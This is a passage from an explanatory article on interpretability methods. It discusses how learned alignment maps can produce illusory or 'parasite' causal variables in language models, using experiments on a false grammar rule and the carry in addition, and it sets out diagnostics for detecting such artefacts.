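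In *A Reply to Makelov et al.* (2024), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues dispute that such cases are necessarily illusions. As later work summarises their argument, the direction of a genuine variable may well have a component that later layers ignore, so finding one doesn't show that the result is an illusion. A variation on the example supports them. If a network stores its variable as (x, x) and later layers read only the second unit, they ignore half of the direction (1, 1), but the second unit still carries x in normal operation. Removing the ignored half wouldn't weaken the swap. It is therefore better to ask whether the part that drives the output is active on ordinary inputs.

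A similar dispute arises in larger models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares learned swaps with whole-state patching, which replaces the entire activation at a location with the source's. In Makelov and colleagues' experiment on the task with the two names, swapping along the illusory direction in one feed-forward block reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the block's whole output increased it by 8%. A large effect from replacing one direction is suspicious when replacing the whole activation at the same location has little effect. But the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine also had a larger effect than whole-state patching, so this comparison can't be the only test.

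You can't reliably detect this kind of illusion from the size of the edit either. Swapping coordinates in a rotated basis never moves an activation further than the distance between the two real activations, so the edit can be an ordinary size.

### Parasite features

Makelov and colleagues' example requires a unit that is dormant on real data. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can produce the same effect from two directions that are both active, provided the network does not normally use the connection between them.

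Their thought experiment uses a deliberately false grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs, so "The woman next to the counter" should continue with "are". A competent model does not use this rule. Suppose a layer has one unit for gender and one for the verb. The gender unit is −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and later computation ignores it. A negative value in the verb unit gives "is" and a positive value gives "are". A singular masculine subject then produces (−1, −1) and a singular feminine subject produces (1, −1).

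Take a linear map that reads along (1, 0) and writes along (1, 1.5). Swapping from the woman into the man gives (−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1.5) = (1, 2), and the model says "are". The test reports that gender controls the verb, although the map made the connection itself. Sutter and colleagues call the combination a parasite feature. It has two ingredients:

- a discriminative direction, along which the activations of the two classes separate;
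- a steering direction, along which moving an activation changes the output predictably.

A successful linear probe gives a direction that separates the values of a property. An expressive enough map can combine that direction with any direction that steers the output, and so make a property that is only readable look as if the network used it.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which an invertible linear map can always do this. Let every activation lie at least D from zero along the discriminative direction, on the side that belongs to its class, and let the output switch once the steering value passes S or −S. Let M be the largest steering value of any activation, G the smallest gap between an activation's steering value and the threshold, and W the widest spread within a class along the discriminative direction. The condition is

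G/W > (M + S)/(2D).

If the two directions are perpendicular, the map multiplies the difference between the classes by a number m and adds the result along the steering direction. m has to be large enough to push even the most distant activation over the threshold, so 2D × m > M + S, and small enough that a swap within a class doesn't change the output, so W × m < G. A suitable m exists exactly when the condition holds. The condition is easy to satisfy when the clusters are tight and well separated.

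The proof also seems to rely on the network already giving the algorithm's answer without a swap. Otherwise a swap between two inputs of the same class, which changes nothing, would leave the wrong answer in place. This condition holds for addition but not for the false grammar rule, where the experiments measure the change in the odds instead.

Parasites need stricter conditions under rotations, because rotations can't amplify. In the toy example, a rotation that reads and writes along (1, 1)/√2 moves the man's activation from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), which is on the border between "is" and "are". If the gender unit ran from −3 to 3, the same swap would give (0, 2) and the model would output "are". In general, the theorem for rotations requires D > M + S, so the classes must be further apart than the whole normal range of the steering direction. It also limits the spread within each class. Rotations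 therefore make parasites rarer but don't rule them out.

### The grammar and addition experiments

Sutter and colleagues trained maps only slightly more expressive than a rotation. Each map rotates the whole activation, applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and swaps one of the two. For the false grammar rule, they used a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, training on 400 pairs and testing on 50. For addition, they used Llama-3.1-8B, which is over 99% accurate on two-digit sums, training on 34,400 pairs and testing on 1,000.

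An established interpretability benchmark, published in 2025, lists the carry as a plausible variable for this task, but rotations had failed to find it. The slightly richer map found it easily, with the best result at layer 20. It also found the false grammar rule, with the best result at layer 4. In both tasks it did clearly better than a rotation.

The gap between the maps depends on the model. The table gives the best score at any layer for the false grammar rule in two other models. The score is logarithmic, and in another experiment in the same paper a score of 3.6 corresponded to a 37-fold change in the relative probability of the two answers.

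| Model | Rotation | Rotation plus two-dimensional linear map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2-1.5b | 2.03 | 2.83 |

In GPT2-medium the rotation did just as well at imposing a rule that no English speaker follows. Sutter and colleagues don't settle why, but one possibility they mention is that rotations find parasites there too, which would weaken the case for using only rotations.

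### Diagnostics for an alignment map

The most direct check is to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network, with the same map family, the same number of swapped coordinates and the same data. A high score there means that the map can solve the task without using anything the network learned. This check would have detected the problem with the nonlinear maps on Pythia. It probably can't detect a parasite, because the directions that steer a verb or a sum come from training, and an untrained network may have none for the map to exploit.

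Testing on held-out vocabulary has a similar limit. It exposed the nonlinear map that had memorised names, but one of Sutter, Yao and colleagues' parasites passed. They trained a map to make the topic of a review control its sentiment, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives absent from training, such as "concert" and "breakfast", and the map still changed the relative probability of "positive" and "negative" 37-fold. The model's representations of topic and sentiment both generalise to new words, so a parasite built from them does too.

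A better check for parasites is to test a variable that nobody thinks the network uses, like a control task for a probe. The carry should change a sum by exactly 10. Sutter, Yao and colleagues retrained the map at layer 20 nine times, so that swapping the carry would change the sum by 1, 2 and so on up to 9. Every version reached at least 96.6%. No sensible algorithm adds 7 when the ones digits overflow, so the map would have succeeded whatever the hypothesis, and its success with 10 is no evidence for the carry.

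Whole-state patching helps with some parasites but not others. Replacing the whole activation at the man's token with the woman's should leave the verb singular, since both subjects are singular, and that contradicts the false rule. For the carry, the fair comparison is a problem that differs from 27 + 64 only in its carry, such as 20 + 61 = 81. Patching the whole activation and swapping the carry should then both give 81, whether or not the carry variable is real.

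With two learned coordinates, a researcher can also map the swap's effect. Sutter, Yao and colleagues set the coordinates of randomly chosen test prompts to points spread evenly over the plane and recorded how the output changed at each point. For real subject–verb agreement, the singular and plural prompts lay inside the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the false grammar rule and the carry, the prompts lay in a region where the output didn't change. In both cases, the classes separated along one diagonal, and the regions that altered the output lay along the other.

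They treat the right angle between the diagonals as a sign of a parasite. The position of the prompts seems to me stronger evidence, because a linear change of coordinates can change an angle but can't move a prompt into a different output region.

Finally, the researcher can delete the subspace that the map found. If the carry passed through those two dimensions of Llama's layer 20, deleting them should lower the model's accuracy on addition. Accuracy went from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random planes at the same layer left it at 99.12% on average over ten trials, with a spread of 0.13 points. The difference might be real, but it is far too small for a subspace that is supposed to determine the tens digit in every sum with a carry.

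Sutter, Yao and colleagues add that models can compensate for deleted components, so a small drop needs the refit check here too. Even if these two dimensions hold a parasite, Llama might still store a carry variable nonlinearly, where neither a rotation nor this map could find it.
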